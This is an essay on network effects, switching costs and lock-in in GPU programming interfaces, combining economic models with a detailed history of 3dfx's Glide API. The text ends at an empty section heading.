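# Network effects and first-mover lock-in in GPU programming interfaces, from early 3D graphics to CUDA

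## How a programming interface gains users and why they stay

A graphics processing unit (GPU) is a chip that runs the same operation on many pieces of data at once. Engineers designed the first ones to draw three-dimensional scenes, mostly for games, and researchers later found that the same hardware works well for the arithmetic used in artificial intelligence. Programs use a GPU through an application programming interface (API), a set of commands for using hardware or other software. Each API has its own commands, so a program written for one will not run on another without extra work.

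Since the mid-1990s, chip makers, software companies and industry committees have competed over which API programmers write for, and 3dfx's Glide, Microsoft's Direct3D and Nvidia's CUDA have each led at some point. Observers disagree about why. The leader's chips may have been faster or cheaper, or programmers and buyers may have stayed because everybody else was there and switching would have taken too much work or money. The reason affects how long a lead will last, and economists have been trying to tell the two cases apart since the 1980s, with the typewriter keyboard as their favourite example.

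### From program to chip

To draw a brick wall, a game calls API commands that supply the corners of the wall's triangles, name the image of bricks to paint on them and order the drawing. The driver is the chip vendor's software that turns these commands into instructions for one chip. It copies the data into the graphics card's memory and queues instructions in that chip's binary format. The chip executes them, and the wall appears on the screen. The API's commands can stay the same for years while the instructions change with each generation of chips, because the vendor updates the driver. An old game therefore runs on a new card. It can also run on a competitor's card if somebody has written a driver for that card that accepts the same commands.

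For scientific computing and AI, programmers also write kernels, which are small programs that run on the GPU as many parallel copies called threads. To add two lists of a million numbers, a programmer writes a kernel that adds one pair, and the GPU applies it to a million pairs. A compiler turns the kernel into the chip's instructions. Writing a correct kernel is often easier than writing a fast one. Chips differ in how much fast memory they have and how many threads they run together, so a kernel written to suit one chip may leave much of another idle.

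Most programmers avoid that work by calling a library of ready-made, tuned code for common operations, such as Nvidia's cuDNN for neural networks. Frameworks such as PyTorch sit above these libraries and let researchers write AI models without using the chip's API directly. A translation layer lets programs written for one API run on hardware built for another. All three affect who has to rewrite which code when a buyer changes chips.

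GPU programming interfaces differ in who owns them. A vendor API, such as Glide or CUDA, belongs to a chip maker and officially runs only on that company's chips. A platform-owner API, such as Direct3D, belongs to the maker of the operating system, and many chip makers implement it. A committee specifies an open standard, such as OpenGL for graphics or OpenCL for general computing, and any vendor may implement it. In *Standardized or Proprietary?* (2021), Wilt, a former development lead for Direct3D, groups Direct3D with CUDA as proprietary, in contrast to OpenGL and OpenCL. This grouping reflects control, since one company can change a proprietary API without a committee's consent, but it omits a difference that matters a good deal to chip makers. A game written for Direct3D adds to the value of every card with a Direct3D driver, while a program written for CUDA adds to the value of Nvidia's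 chips alone.

### Why a popular product gets cheaper or better

Size brings several different advantages, which people tend to lump together. The oldest is economies of scale in production. *Typing Errors* (1996), an article in Reason magazine by the economists Stan Liebowitz and Stephen Margolis, gives the example of a steel mill, which spreads its fixed costs over more tons as it makes more steel. A chip maker likewise spreads the cost of a design over every chip it sells, and it gains this advantage even if its customers don't care whether anyone else owns one.

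With a network effect, buyers care how many other people use a product. Katz and Shapiro (1985), in *Network Externalities, Competition, and Compatibility*, distinguish direct effects from indirect ones, which work through a second product. Telephones have a direct effect because each new subscriber gives existing subscribers one more person to call. Personal computers have an indirect effect because buyers consider how many others are buying similar hardware, knowing that software companies will write more programs for it. GPUs closely fit the second case, since more users of a chip attract more software for it, which attracts more users. There is also a smaller direct effect, because programmers who use the same API can exchange code and answer each other's questions.

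Katz and Shapiro also argue that compatibility determines how far a network extends. Any stereo phonograph could play any company's records, so the number of phonographs of one brand did not affect the supply of records. Quadraphonic players used incompatible technologies, which split the market into separate networks. By the same reasoning, the network for a vendor API is that company's installed base, meaning the hardware already in users' hands that can run the API. For an open standard or a platform-owner API, it is the combined installed base of every company with a working driver.

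A switching cost is the money, time and performance a user or developer loses by changing API. Even an API's only user would face this cost if they had old programs that relied on it. In their survey of switching costs and network effects, Farrell and Klemperer find that switching costs discourage sellers from trying to win each other's existing customers but can encourage small-scale entry, presumably because a seller with captive customers has reason to keep its price high and lose some new customers to entrants. Strong network effects make new customers hard to win too, and a market can tip to a single supplier.

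Learning helps an interface both gain and keep users. Programmers learn the habits of one API, which raises their switching costs, and vendors learn from its use where their drivers fail and which operations need tuning. First-mover advantage is best understood as what an early entrant may gain through forces such as these. Being first guarantees little by itself. Liebowitz and Margolis point out in their Reason article that the Beta video recorder reached the market before VHS and that DOS was not the first operating system.

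### The loop and the developer's sum

Put together, these forces can form a loop:

1. A vendor sells a chip that runs some program people want faster than other chips do, or at a lower price.
2. Buyers take it up, and the installed base for its API grows.
3. Developers write more software for that API, because it now reaches more customers.
4. They tune the software on the chips their customers own, and the vendor improves its driver and libraries for the programs that have become popular.
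5. The chip now runs that software better than a rival of equal raw capability would, and more buyers choose it.

The tuning in the fourth step makes software run faster on the incumbent's chip, so a buyer who compares two chips on existing software may correctly find the incumbent's faster even if the rival's hardware is just as good. Under an open standard or an API controlled by a platform owner, the second and third steps help every vendor with a driver, and only part of the tuning favours one vendor.

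Whether the third step happens depends on whether developers would profit from supporting another API. They would if the share of buyers who need that API × total copies sold × margin per copy exceeds the cost of porting the program to it. For example, suppose a game would sell 100,000 copies at a margin of $20 each, or $2 million in all. If a port to a second API costs $150,000, it is profitable when more than 7.5% of buyers need that API. If the port costs $15,000, the threshold falls to 0.75%.

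The rule counts only sales that the port adds. If half of the owners of the second kind of card could already run the game through another API it supports, the threshold for the $150,000 port doubles to 15%. Higher sales lower the threshold, so a game that sells a million copies can justify the same port at 0.75%. Large studios can therefore afford to support chips that small studios ignore, and a minority API can survive, at least for a while, on a few big titles. The porting cost should also include testing and updates after release, which can continue for years after the original work ends.

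A single developer choosing which hardware to support can treat the rest of the industry as fixed, but other developers are making the same choice at the same time. *Network Effects, Software Provision, and Standardization* (Church and Gandal, 1992) models a market in which software firms' choices determine the value, and so the market share, of competing hardware. A firm that adds a title to one kind of hardware makes that hardware more attractive and enlarges its own pool of customers, but it also faces more competition there. The larger pool of customers outweighs the added competition when customers place a high value on additional software, when the two kinds of hardware are close substitutes, or when there are many software varieties. Software firms then concentrate on one kind of hardware, which becomes the standard without a committee choosing it.

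In the model, such markets standardise too little, because a software firm can escape competition by writing for the hardware other firms neglect, even where customers would prefer everything in one place. Clements, another economist, had argued that a larger number of software firms makes a single standard less likely. Church and Gandal reworked that model in *Direct and Indirect Network Effects are Equivalent* and found that it makes one more likely. In their formulas, the number of independent titles on a single standard is √(A·t/f) − 1, where A is the mass of customers, t measures how much they mind using software that does not quite suit them, and f is the cost of developing a title. If customers are split evenly between two incompatible kinds of hardware, each kind gets √(A·t/2f) − 1 titles. With an invented value of 200 for A·t/f, the single standard supports about 13 titles and the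 divided market 9 on each side, so every customer has fewer programs to choose from even though the industry pays to develop 18 instead of 13.

### How a small lead can decide a market

Arthur (1989), in *Competing Technologies, Increasing Returns, and Lock-In by Historical Events*, showed that chance can decide the outcome when users arrive one after another and each picks the option that is better at the time. Suppose a user prefers API B, with a stand-alone value of b, to API A, with a stand-alone value of a, and each earlier adopter of an API adds s to that API's value. The user picks A if a + s × (adopters of A) exceeds b + s × (adopters of B), which happens once A's lead in adopters exceeds (b − a)/s.

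If a is 75, b is 100 and s is 2, the critical lead is 12.5. Suppose 60 users have chosen A and 47 have chosen B, a lead of 13. To a newcomer who prefers B, A is worth 195 and B is worth 194, so the newcomer chooses A. Everyone after that also chooses A, because users who prefer A were choosing it already and each new adopter widens the gap.

Suppose the market's other type of user values A at 93 and B at 80, with the same gain of 2 per adopter. These users choose B once it leads by more than 6.5 users. If both types are equally common and arrive in random order, each arrival is equally likely to raise or lower A's lead by one. The online appendix *Arthur's model of competing technologies with increasing returns* treats the two critical leads as points of no return, and the market eventually reaches one of them. Here A takes the market at a lead of 13 and B at a lead of 7. If the two start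 level, A has a 7 in 20 chance, or 35%, which seems reasonable because its average stand-alone value is lower (84 against 90). A head start of six users raises A's chance to 65%.

The result gets harder to reverse with time. When A leads by 13, a subsidy worth slightly more than 1 would bring the next user who prefers B back to B. At a lead of 113, the subsidy must exceed 201. Arthur (1983) found in an earlier version of the argument, *On Competing Technologies and Historical Small Events*, that small taxes or subsidies have no effect once a market has locked in.

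Arthur acknowledges the simplifications in that 1983 paper, and two of them matter a lot for GPUs. First, nobody owns the technologies in his model, so no company can cut a price or pay for a library to win the next user. Second, each adopter adds the same value as the last. Arthur notes that two technologies can share a market if the gains level off. They plausibly do level off for APIs, since a chip's first good mathematics library matters far more to its users than its tenth.

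Arthur's users look only at past adoption. Real buyers also guess at the future, because a GPU that loses its developers next year is a poor purchase today. In Katz and Shapiro's model, buyers form expectations about the size of each network before they buy, and an outcome counts as an equilibrium only if those expectations come true. The same products and costs can have more than one. An invented example with two equally good chips shows this. The keenest buyer would pay $100 for a chip that nobody else uses, and a network of y million users adds $400 × y/(1 + y) to what any buyer will pay. Production costs nothing. Solving the model gives these results:

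| Situation | Firm 1 sells | Firm 2 sells | Firm 1's profit | Firm 2's profit | Total gain to buyers and firms |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Incompatible chips, buyers expect an even split | 1.00 million | 1.00 million | $100 million | $100 million | $400 million |
| Incompatible chips, buyers expect firm 1 to dominate | 1.78 million | 0 | $317 million | 0 | $476 million |
| Compatible chips | 1.30 million | 1.30 million | $168 million | $168 million | $671 million |

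Firm 1 dominates in the second row only because buyers expect it to. The third row explains much of the conflict over APIs. Compatibility would raise the total gain by $195 million before the cost of achieving it, but firm 1 would lose $149 million. Katz and Shapiro conclude more generally that firms with large networks or good reputations tend to oppose compatibility even when it would benefit society, while small firms tend to favour it, sometimes even when it costs more than it is worth.

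That conclusion may be weaker when firms can compete on price. Chen, Doraszelski and Harrington (2009) found that firms with similar installed bases choose compatibility as long as network effects are not too strong. If one firm pulls ahead and makes its product incompatible, the smaller firm cuts its price until the gap closes and both have reason to be compatible again. How much this would help a small chip maker depends on how strong the network effects are and whether it can afford the price cuts.

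An installed base can also complicate the move to a better standard. Farrell and Saloner (1986), in *Installed Base and Compatibility*, consider users who can only switch gradually. The first to switch suffer most from incompatibility, because they give up the old network before the new one has grown. Users may therefore stay with the old standard even when switching would be better overall, which Farrell and Saloner call excess inertia. The opposite failure, excess momentum, can occur when newcomers rush to the new standard without regard for the users they leave stranded on the old one. Their 1985 paper had shown that users who all want the same thing, and know it, will move together to a better standard. Inertia arises when each is unsure that the others will follow.

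Companies can exploit these moments. Farrell and Saloner show that a temporary price cut can keep a rival out permanently. They also show that announcing a product before it exists can determine whether a new standard takes hold, because customers who wait for the product do not add to the old installed base. In their analysis, such tactics may or may not harm society.

### The dispute over lock-in

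*Clio and the Economics of QWERTY* (David, 1985), a short history of the standard keyboard, persuaded many readers that lock-in happens in practice as well as in models. Christopher Sholes arranged the keys in the 1860s and 1870s to stop the type bars of an early typewriter from jamming. At the start of the 1880s there were probably not many more than 5,000 typewriters with this layout in the United States, and competing designs soon eliminated the jamming. Some came with an "Ideal" keyboard, whose home row held ten letters that could spell over 70% of English words. Nevertheless, between 1895 and 1905 the main makers of these competing machines began to offer QWERTY as an option.

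David's explanation starts with touch typing, which teachers developed on QWERTY machines in the late 1880s. Employers bought QWERTY machines because typists knew the layout, which gave more typists a reason to learn it. Manufacturers could rearrange their keys cheaply, while retraining typists was expensive, so rival manufacturers copied QWERTY. A body of GPU code is comparable to typists' habits, but a chip maker that wants to copy a popular programming interface faces technical work that typewriter makers did not, and the interface's owner may object.

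David also held that QWERTY was the wrong standard, citing wartime US Navy experiments in which the gains from August Dvorak's keyboard repaid the cost of retraining within ten days. Liebowitz and Margolis (1990), in *The Fable of the Keys*, reviewed the typing experiments and ergonomic studies and found virtually no evidence that QWERTY was inferior. The Reason article describes flaws in the Navy report. Fourteen typists retrained on Dvorak went from 32 to 56 words a minute after 83 hours, a gain of 75%, while 18 typists given extra QWERTY training improved by 28% from 29 words a minute. But the experimenters compared the first and last tests for the Dvorak group, and the averages of the first four and last four tests for the QWERTY group. Averaging the first four tests was enough to cut the measured QWERTY gain by almost half. According to a later researcher, the experiment was run by Dvorak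 himself, then a lieutenant commander, who owned the patent on the keyboard.

The Navy result is therefore weak evidence. Most later work also questions whether inferior standards become locked in. Kay (2013), in *Lock-in, path dependence, and the internationalization of QWERTY*, concluded that QWERTY and its national variants were highly efficient adaptations to their users' needs. Jane Takes On History's *Battle of the Keys* (2021), a blog post, reports that the economists Tanjim Hossain and John Morgan looked for lasting attachment to inferior products in laboratory markets and found none. But a laboratory session can hardly reproduce fifteen years of accumulated code, so the experiment tests the effect of other people's choices better than it tests switching costs.

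The critics accept that history matters. Liebowitz and Margolis (1995), in *Path Dependence, Lock-in, and History*, separate three claims that "path dependence" can cover. The first is that past investment may shape today's choice without any error, as when a firm keeps using a machine that still works well. The second is that a choice may have been reasonable given the information available but look regrettable later. Only the third involves a market persisting in a mistake that people could know about and profitably correct.

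Companies may stay with an interface because switching costs more than they would gain, or because none will move first, and the two situations can be similar. In an invented example, a thousand companies use API A, and each would gain $1 million if all of them moved to API B. If rewriting the code costs each company $1.2 million, they are right to stay, even though they would all pick B if they were starting again. If rewriting costs only $400,000, each would be $600,000 better off if all moved. But a company that moves alone gains only $200,000, because B has few libraries until others arrive, so none will go first. Both situations are lock-in in the usual sense, which is that users keep an option because of past adoption though they would choose another if starting afresh. Only the second is a market failure of the kind that Liebowitz and Margolis doubt is common.

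Spulber's *Unlocking Technology* (2008) argues that lock-in is rare because users coordinate. A few large users can bargain directly, and firms can coordinate the choices of larger groups. Companies also have reason to make their products interoperate when that is efficient. Liebowitz and Margolis add that ownership and contracts can address many network effects. This fits a vendor API fairly well, because the owner can afford to help the first users if it will profit from later ones.

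This argument works well against Arthur's model, in which no one owns the technologies and users act alone. It is weaker against Katz and Shapiro, since an owner who invests in its own network may also refuse to connect it to others. Farrell and Klemperer conclude that firms, especially dominant ones, probably seek incompatibility too often. Spulber's mechanisms should also work better for some buyers than for others. A handful of cloud companies can coordinate or pay for the missing libraries themselves much more easily than millions of game players can.

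### What would count as evidence

A large market share is consistent with both explanations, and so is a benchmark win. Arthur's 1983 paper illustrates the second point with cars. Steam and petrol engines competed in the 1890s, and petrol gained a decisive edge in North America around 1896 to 1898 because of one or two temporarily better designs. Over the following decades, most development went into petrol engines. They did become superior, but partly because they had been adopted, so their superiority cannot fully explain why they were adopted. In a reply to critics, David likewise argued that judging path dependence requires comparing whole alternative histories, including ones that did not happen, which is difficult.

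The most direct way to tell whether past adoption contributes to an incumbent's lead is to run the same task on its chip and a rival's, after comparable engineering effort on each, and compare the cost per unit of work. If the incumbent's chip does the work for less, that is reason enough for its users to stay. If it does so only on software that developers have tuned for it over many years, past adoption accounts for part of its lead.

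Newcomers' choices help distinguish switching costs from network effects, because newcomers have no old code to rewrite. If new companies choose the challenger while established ones stay with the incumbent, switching costs are probably keeping the established ones there. If newcomers also choose the incumbent, even though a challenger performs better on equally tuned code, the more likely cause is a network effect, in which they want the incumbent's libraries, trained staff and other users.

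A sudden change in porting costs is close to a natural experiment. In the game example, a tenfold fall in the cost of a port lowered the threshold from 7.5% of buyers to 0.75%. If a translation layer or other new tool cuts the cost this sharply and users then leave, the old cost was keeping them. If they stay even though they could leave cheaply and with little loss of speed, the incumbent's product probably suits them better. Drawing that conclusion also requires checking that the tool ports the whole program, since a port that fails on part of the code has not removed the cost.

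Prices are a rougher indication of lock-in. Buyers who pay more for the incumbent's chip than its extra speed justifies may be paying to avoid rewriting their software, or for reliable supply and support. The dates when users switched are often easier to establish. An incumbent that loses its users soon after a rival offers a faster or cheaper chip had little lock-in. The case for lock-in is much stronger when users stay through several years of better offers and leave only after their software becomes available elsewhere.

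## Glide's rise and fall, 1995 to 2000

In 1996 most action games for the PC still ran under MS-DOS, which had no common way to use a 3D chip. Each chip maker supplied a library that worked only with its own chip. Maher (2023) explains in *The Next Generation in Graphics, Part 3* that DOS was too basic to support a software layer that could translate one set of commands into instructions for every card. A studio that wanted its game to run on five kinds of card had to make five versions.

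Few people owned any one card, so a port seldom earned back its cost, and card makers paid for it instead. Activision's MechWarrior 2 came out in at least half a dozen versions for different chips. The card makers paid Activision in advance and bundled the game with their cards. People who had bought one of the less successful cards often never got another game that used it. Each payment got a card maker only one title, but it needed studios to write later games for its card at their own expense.

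Gary Tarolli, Scott Sellers and Ross Smith, who had worked for the workstation maker Silicon Graphics, founded 3dfx (spelled 3Dfx until 1999) in 1994. Throughout 1995 they sent somebody to every gathering of game developers they could find. They had no chips yet, so they showed simulations on Silicon Graphics workstations. Smith later called this outreach the most important thing the company ever did, ahead of designing the chips. According to the IEEE Computer Society's *Famous Graphics Chips 3Dfx’s Voodoo*, Glide ran on those workstations' operating system as well as on DOS, so developers could presumably start writing for the Voodoo chips before anyone could buy them.

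### What Glide did

3dfx's programmers made Glide by cutting down OpenGL, which Silicon Graphics had created. OpenGL had more than 300 calls and Glide had fewer than 100. Much of the difference is work that Glide left to the game. Drawing a 3D scene takes two stages. In the geometry stage, the computer works out where the corners of each triangle fall on the screen, and in rasterization it fills in the pixels between them. OpenGL covers both stages, but Glide, like the Voodoo chips, handled only rasterization.

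The company's manual, 3Dfx Interactive's *Glide 3.0 Programming Guide* (1998), describes Glide as a software "micro-layer" over the hardware. In the versions before 3.0, a game drew a triangle roughly like this:

1. The PC's main processor worked out where each corner belonged on the screen, including the division by distance that makes far objects look small.
2. The game put the results into a fixed data structure that held the corner's position, colour and transparency. The structure also held depth in the forms the chip used, such as 65,535 divided by the distance.
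3. The game copied the image for the triangle's surface into the texture chip's own memory and set the drawing modes, which stayed in force until the game changed them.
4. The game called a drawing function, and Glide passed the numbers to the chip.
5. The chip calculated the colour of each pixel, checked whether something nearer already covered it, reduced the colour from 24 bits to 16 and stored the result.

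Because the data already suited the chip, Glide had little to do in the fourth step. 3dfx's rule of thumb was that Glide should slow a program by no more than 5% to 10% compared with writing directly to the chip's registers. A game that could reach 60 frames a second by direct access should manage at least about 54 through Glide. The lasting modes also saved time because a game didn't have to resend the same settings with every triangle. If a game drawing 200,000 triangles a second sent one unnecessary four-byte setting with each, it would waste 800 kilobytes a second on the connection between the processor and the card.

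Glide's close fit to the hardware caused problems with 3dfx's own second product, the Voodoo Rush (1997). The Rush combined the 3D chip with another company's 2D chip, and the layout of its display memory depended on that partner. 3dfx's *Porting Guide* listed three code changes that developers had to make before DOS games would run on it. In Glide 3.0 (1998), 3dfx dropped the fixed data structure and let each program define its own. Programs could also hand over positions before the division by distance, because 3dfx expected later chips to do that division. The Voodoo2, released the same year, ran nearly all existing Voodoo games unchanged.

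### How a late chip overtook an early one

Rendition, another start-up and 3dfx's closest competitor, reached the market before 3dfx. It had announced its chip earlier and courted developers just as hard. Creative Labs, the best-known maker of PC sound cards, began selling cards with Rendition's Vérité chip in June 1996. Rendition also had Quake, the most sought-after game. John Carmack, the lead programmer at id Software, shared part of the game's code before its release, and Rendition's staff wrote a version for the Vérité. Carmack called the chip "the premier platform for Quake".

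The first Voodoo cards arrived that autumn from two smaller companies, Diamond and Orchid. They cost about $300, nearly twice as much as a Vérité card, and owners still needed a separate card for 2D display. Rendition had an early start, a large distributor and an exclusive version of the most popular game, but these advantages were not enough to secure a lead.

Rendition's Vérité chip was slow at depth buffering, the usual method for hiding objects that lie behind others. In depth buffering, the chip records the distance of whatever it has drawn at each pixel and draws over it only with something nearer, which takes a lot of memory traffic. This cut the Vérité's drawing speed almost in half, and Rendition's programmers got Quake to run acceptably only by sorting objects in software. The Voodoo did depth buffering with no loss of speed, so programmers who wrote for it got a faster game and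 could skip the sorting.

In November 1996 the British studio Core Design released a free patch that let its new game Tomb Raider use a Voodoo card. Players reported that the patch made a slightly jerky game perfectly smooth. Maher estimates that tens or even hundreds of thousands of Voodoo cards were given as Christmas presents that year. The lower figure looks more likely, because 3dfx's revenue for all of 1996 was $6.4 million, with about $5.2 million from chips for PCs. At that revenue, 200,000 sets of chips would have sold for about $26 each, which seems too little for the main part of a $300 card.

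In January 1997 id Software released GLQuake, a version of Quake that Carmack had written himself. On a 200 MHz Pentium PC with a Voodoo card, it ran at 70 frames a second, against 41 for the version that used only the processor, and it looked much better. These figures compare a Voodoo with no 3D card, so they don't measure the Voodoo's advantage over the Vérité.

Carmack wrote GLQuake for OpenGL, and 3dfx produced a driver called MiniGL that translated the game's OpenGL commands into Glide commands. Until 1998, no other maker of consumer chips had a working OpenGL driver for the game, so for about a year GLQuake helped to sell Voodoo cards almost as a Glide game would have. But GLQuake could run on any company's chips if they had a decent OpenGL driver, whereas a Glide game could run on a rival's chips only through a licence or a translation layer. Hexen II and Quake II also used OpenGL,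 so some of the games that did most for 3dfx's reputation did not lock anyone in to its chips.

Falling memory prices also helped. Each Voodoo card needed 4 megabytes, and once new factories in East Asia made memory cheap, the card's price dropped below $200. By the middle of 1997, the Vérité could no longer compete. The magazine Computer Gaming World recommended a 3dfx card to readers who wanted "full support for a gamut of games". By then people were buying the card for its software as well as its speed, which is an indirect network effect. But developers had originally chosen the Voodoo because it was fast at something their games needed and the Vérité did badly.

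3dfx's revenue rose to $44.1 million in 1997, and the company worked to keep developers loyal. 3Dfx Interactive's *Amendment No. 2 to Form S-1 Registration Statement* (1998), a prospectus for a share sale, describes a "Buddy Program" that assigned a 3dfx software engineer to each important studio. The engineer visited the developers and helped them get the most from the chip. More than 600 developers and publishers belonged to the company's wider support programme, and 3dfx gave selected studios early hardware so that games would be ready when a new card went on sale.

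### A popular API with a small base

During 1997 most game developers moved from DOS to Windows 95. Under Windows, a game written for Direct3D or OpenGL could run on any card with a suitable driver, so developers no longer needed to write a separate version for each chip. 3dfx supplied drivers for both interfaces but worried that games written for every card would ignore features that only the Voodoo had, so it also brought Glide to Windows and urged developers to keep using it.

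At the end of 1997, stores were selling 86 PC games that used 3dfx's chips, and 3dfx's prospectus gives the API for 20 of them. Ten used only Glide, four used both Glide and Direct3D, four used only Direct3D and two used OpenGL. 3dfx chose these examples, so we can't work out exact shares from them. One of the 20, Tomb Raider II, used Direct3D. It was the sequel to the game that had first made the Voodoo popular.

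Under the heading "Adoption of Glide", the prospectus warned investors that 3dfx's success would depend substantially on developers' use of Glide, and that the company could not promise enough of them would adopt it or keep using it. Direct3D and OpenGL already had far more users and software, and studios that had written for them might face extra costs to port a game to Glide. Companies list risks in prospectuses partly to protect themselves from lawsuits, so a warning alone is weak evidence. But this one is specific, and 3dfx published it a year before its position began to weaken.

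3dfx also warned about Intel, which had taken a licence to an early version of Glide, and an option on later ones, when it invested in 3dfx in November 1996. Intel had not used the licence, but 3dfx wrote that if Intel ever built Glide into its own chips, this could "substantially reduce or even eliminate" any advantage 3dfx's products had. Intel's support would also have made Glide far more attractive to developers. Intel sold 6.5 million of its i740 graphics chips in 1998, so Glide support on them would have more than doubled the number of new chips able to run it that year. 3dfx seems to have feared losing its exclusive claim to Glide more than it valued this growth.

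The base needed enlarging. Glaskowsky (1999), in *Intel Stakes 3D Claim, But ATI Takes Lead*, an article in the trade newsletter Microprocessor Report, gives the research firm 4th Wave's estimates for 1998:

| Chip maker | 3D chips sold in 1998 | Share |
|---|---|---|
| ATI | 24.5 million | 34% |
| S3 | 15.2 million | 21% |
| Intel | 6.5 million | 9% |
| Nvidia | 6.4 million | 9% |
| Matrox | 5.3 million | 7% |
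| 3dfx | 5.2 million | 7% |
| Others | 8.5 million | 12% |

3dfx dominated games, but most 3D chips went into ordinary computers whose buyers had not asked for one. PC manufacturers chose those chips for their price, video features and reliable drivers. Until late 1998, 3dfx mainly sold parts for an expensive add-in card. The Voodoo Banshee, which handled both 2D and 3D, then became its highest-volume product, but 3dfx had no presence in business PCs, a market more than twice the size of the one it served. In that market, support for Glide, the favourite API of game players, was a reason not to buy. Glaskowsky suggested that no sane manager would give staff something called the "Voodoo Banshee", and recommended changing the name and removing Glide.

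3dfx's managers knew about the other market and did not much want it. Sellers said in 1997 that it didn't matter if 20 million people owned a competitor's chip, because few of them bought games. He had a point, since a game studio cares about its own customers, and 3dfx's share among people who bought action games was much higher than 7%. 3dfx also tried to add other machines, with mixed success. Arcade companies used Voodoo chips, and 3dfx promoted Glide as an easy way to bring arcade games to the PC. A contract with Sega might have put 3dfx's technology into a home console, but Sega chose a rival design in July 1997.

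Voodoo owners could also run Direct3D games, which weakened the case for a Glide port. Consider again a game with 100,000 likely sales, a margin of $20 a copy and a $150,000 port, and suppose that 40,000 of the buyers own a Voodoo. If the game otherwise runs only in software, a Glide version may persuade many of them to buy. If a Direct3D version already runs on their cards, the port needs 7,500 extra sales to cover its cost, so nearly one Voodoo owner in five must be someone who would buy the game only with Glide support. This became harder to achieve as Direct3D improved.

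After 1997, supporting Glide gave developers access to few additional customers. It still gave them speed, special effects, engineering help from 3dfx and the right to print a well-known logo on the box. All of these depended on 3dfx keeping its technical lead and continuing to spend money on developers.

### The lead disappears in 1999

Nvidia, founded in 1993, had caught up with 3dfx in some tests by the beginning of 1999. Its Riva TNT was among the fastest chips in a benchmark based on six real games, alongside 3dfx's Voodoo2 and Banshee. PC Magazine found that the Banshee was faster at a standard resolution with 16-bit colour and the TNT was faster at higher settings.

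3dfx's next chip, the Voodoo3, went on sale in spring 1999 against Nvidia's TNT2. In April, Glaskowsky (1999) compared the two in *3D-Chip Leaders Push the Envelope* and found little difference in speed. The fastest Voodoo3 could draw 183 million pixels a second with two textures on each, against 175 million for the TNT2. With one texture, the TNT2 could reach 350 million, but the Voodoo3 was still the fastest card available in many games. The Voodoo3 was essentially a Banshee with a second texture unit and a clock speed of 183 MHz instead of 100.

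The Voodoo3 was also still limited to 16-bit colour, or about 65,000 shades, while the TNT2 offered 32-bit colour, with almost 17 million. Glaskowsky noted that few games of the time looked better in 32-bit colour. But buyers compared lists of features, and 3dfx could hardly use an advertising campaign to explain why a missing feature did not matter. In the Glide manual, 3dfx had presented 16-bit output as a way to get realistic images without paying for more memory. That was sensible in 1996, when memory was expensive, but the limit became a handicap as memory prices fell.

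Glaskowsky thought the TNT2 lacked only one important feature, the ability to run Glide games. New Glide games were still appearing, and studios sometimes took months to port them to Direct3D or OpenGL. He judged this enough to ensure 3dfx "a large share of the gaming market through the Christmas ...", although that share would probably shrink. This is the clearest estimate from the period of how well Glide protected 3dfx from competitors. He had just called the TNT2 a comparable chip with better features, yet he expected exclusive games to delay its effect by about eight months.

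### The purchase of STB

By then 3dfx had decided to make its own cards, which damaged its route to customers. It had always sold chips to other companies, which built the cards, advertised them and got them into shops. In December 1998 it agreed to buy one of these companies, STB Systems. Maher reports that the founders saw little reason to share the profit with middlemen less famous than 3dfx.

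The joint merger document that 3Dfx and STB (1999) sent to shareholders describes the sales each company stood to lose. Diamond had provided about 32% of 3dfx's revenue in 1998 and Creative about 26%, or $117.5 million together. 3dfx had told card makers that it would not sell them its new generations of chips, and it expected its sales to these two companies to fall sharply. STB stood to lose even more, because cards with Nvidia's chips had brought in $170.1 million, or 63.9% of its sales, and it did not expect to use Nvidia's chips in any new product. In effect, the merged company planned to replace more than half of each partner's business with sales of cards based on 3dfx's own chips.

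Intel had tried something similar shortly before, selling cards based on its 740 chip. Other card makers turned to different chip suppliers, and Intel left the card business within months. ATI was very successful with its own cards, but it did not sell chips to competing card makers. Glaskowsky concluded that a chip maker must choose between selling chips and making cards in each part of the market, and he called the STB purchase risky. In his account, retail was the least of STB's attractions because 3dfx already did well there, so the gain had to come from STB's contracts with PC manufacturers. Many of those contracts were for cards with Nvidia's chips.

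### Wrappers and lawsuits

Others were meanwhile trying to end Glide's exclusivity with wrappers, which translate a game's Glide calls into calls to another API. Hobbyists had written several by spring 1999. The Register's *3dfx wraps up wrapper Web sites* (1999) reports that 3dfx's lawyers wrote to sites demanding that they remove the wrappers. One programmer, Scott Cutler, lost his whole website when his hosting company took it down.

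3dfx argued that the wrapper developers had used its software development kit, whose licence did not permit this. The argument was harder to apply to at least one wrapper, Clide, whose developer had read the licence, decided not to download the kit and worked from examples and web pages instead. He blamed this for Clide's poorer picture quality. None of the wrappers yet matched Glide's speed and quality. One developer, a high-school student, said he had no money to fight 3dfx in court, so the legal question stayed open.

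Creative had provided a quarter of 3dfx's revenue in 1998, but it had the means to compete with 3dfx. On 13 May 1999, the day 3dfx completed its purchase of STB, Creative (1999) announced Unified, a free wrapper for its cards with Nvidia's TNT chip. Unified translated Glide calls into Direct3D, which let owners of those cards play games written for 3dfx's hardware. The Register's *Creative unwraps 3dfx Wrapper* (1999) pointed out that the program could work with any Direct3D card, but Creative restricted it to its own.

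3dfx sued Creative later that year. According to Tech Monitor, 3dfx accused Creative of putting Glide source code into Unified in breach of a licence agreement, and Creative replied that it had used none of 3dfx's code for the translation. 3dfx said that developers had written 200 Glide titles and were working on 100 more, while Creative said that only a small number of "Glide-only" games remained. Both may have been right, because 3dfx's figure included games that also supported Direct3D. Owners of Nvidia cards needed translation only for the Glide-only games, since their cards already ran the others.

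Wrappers are a poor test of lock-in, even though they made it much easier to move Glide games to another card. The early wrappers worked badly, and 3dfx's lawyers discouraged people from improving them. Unified appeared within weeks of the TNT2, so it is impossible to tell whether a player who bought an Nvidia card that summer did so because of the wrapper or the new chip. The lawsuits do show that 3dfx thought exclusive games sold enough cards to justify suing a company that had recently been one of its two largest customers.

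3dfx soon softened its public position. In Andrawes (1999), *3dfx Interview (September 1999)*, the interviewer suggested there was no longer any reason to use Glide. 3dfx replied that it would support whatever developers asked for, and agreed that OpenGL and Direct3D had made "tremendous strides". In December 3dfx released Glide's source code and the specifications of its chips up to the Banshee. GameSpot's *3dfx Open Sources Glide* explained that Glide had flourished when Direct3D lacked features and people thought of OpenGL as a tool for engineers, and that 3dfx could not afford enough programmers to keep up with Microsoft.

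3dfx opened Glide only after its network had weakened, as Katz and Shapiro's model would suggest. An open Glide might have attracted other chip makers in 1997, but by the end of 1999 they had no use for it because Direct3D already reached all their customers. Even then, 3dfx was not entirely open, since it continued its breach-of-contract case against Creative.

### Three explanations for the collapse

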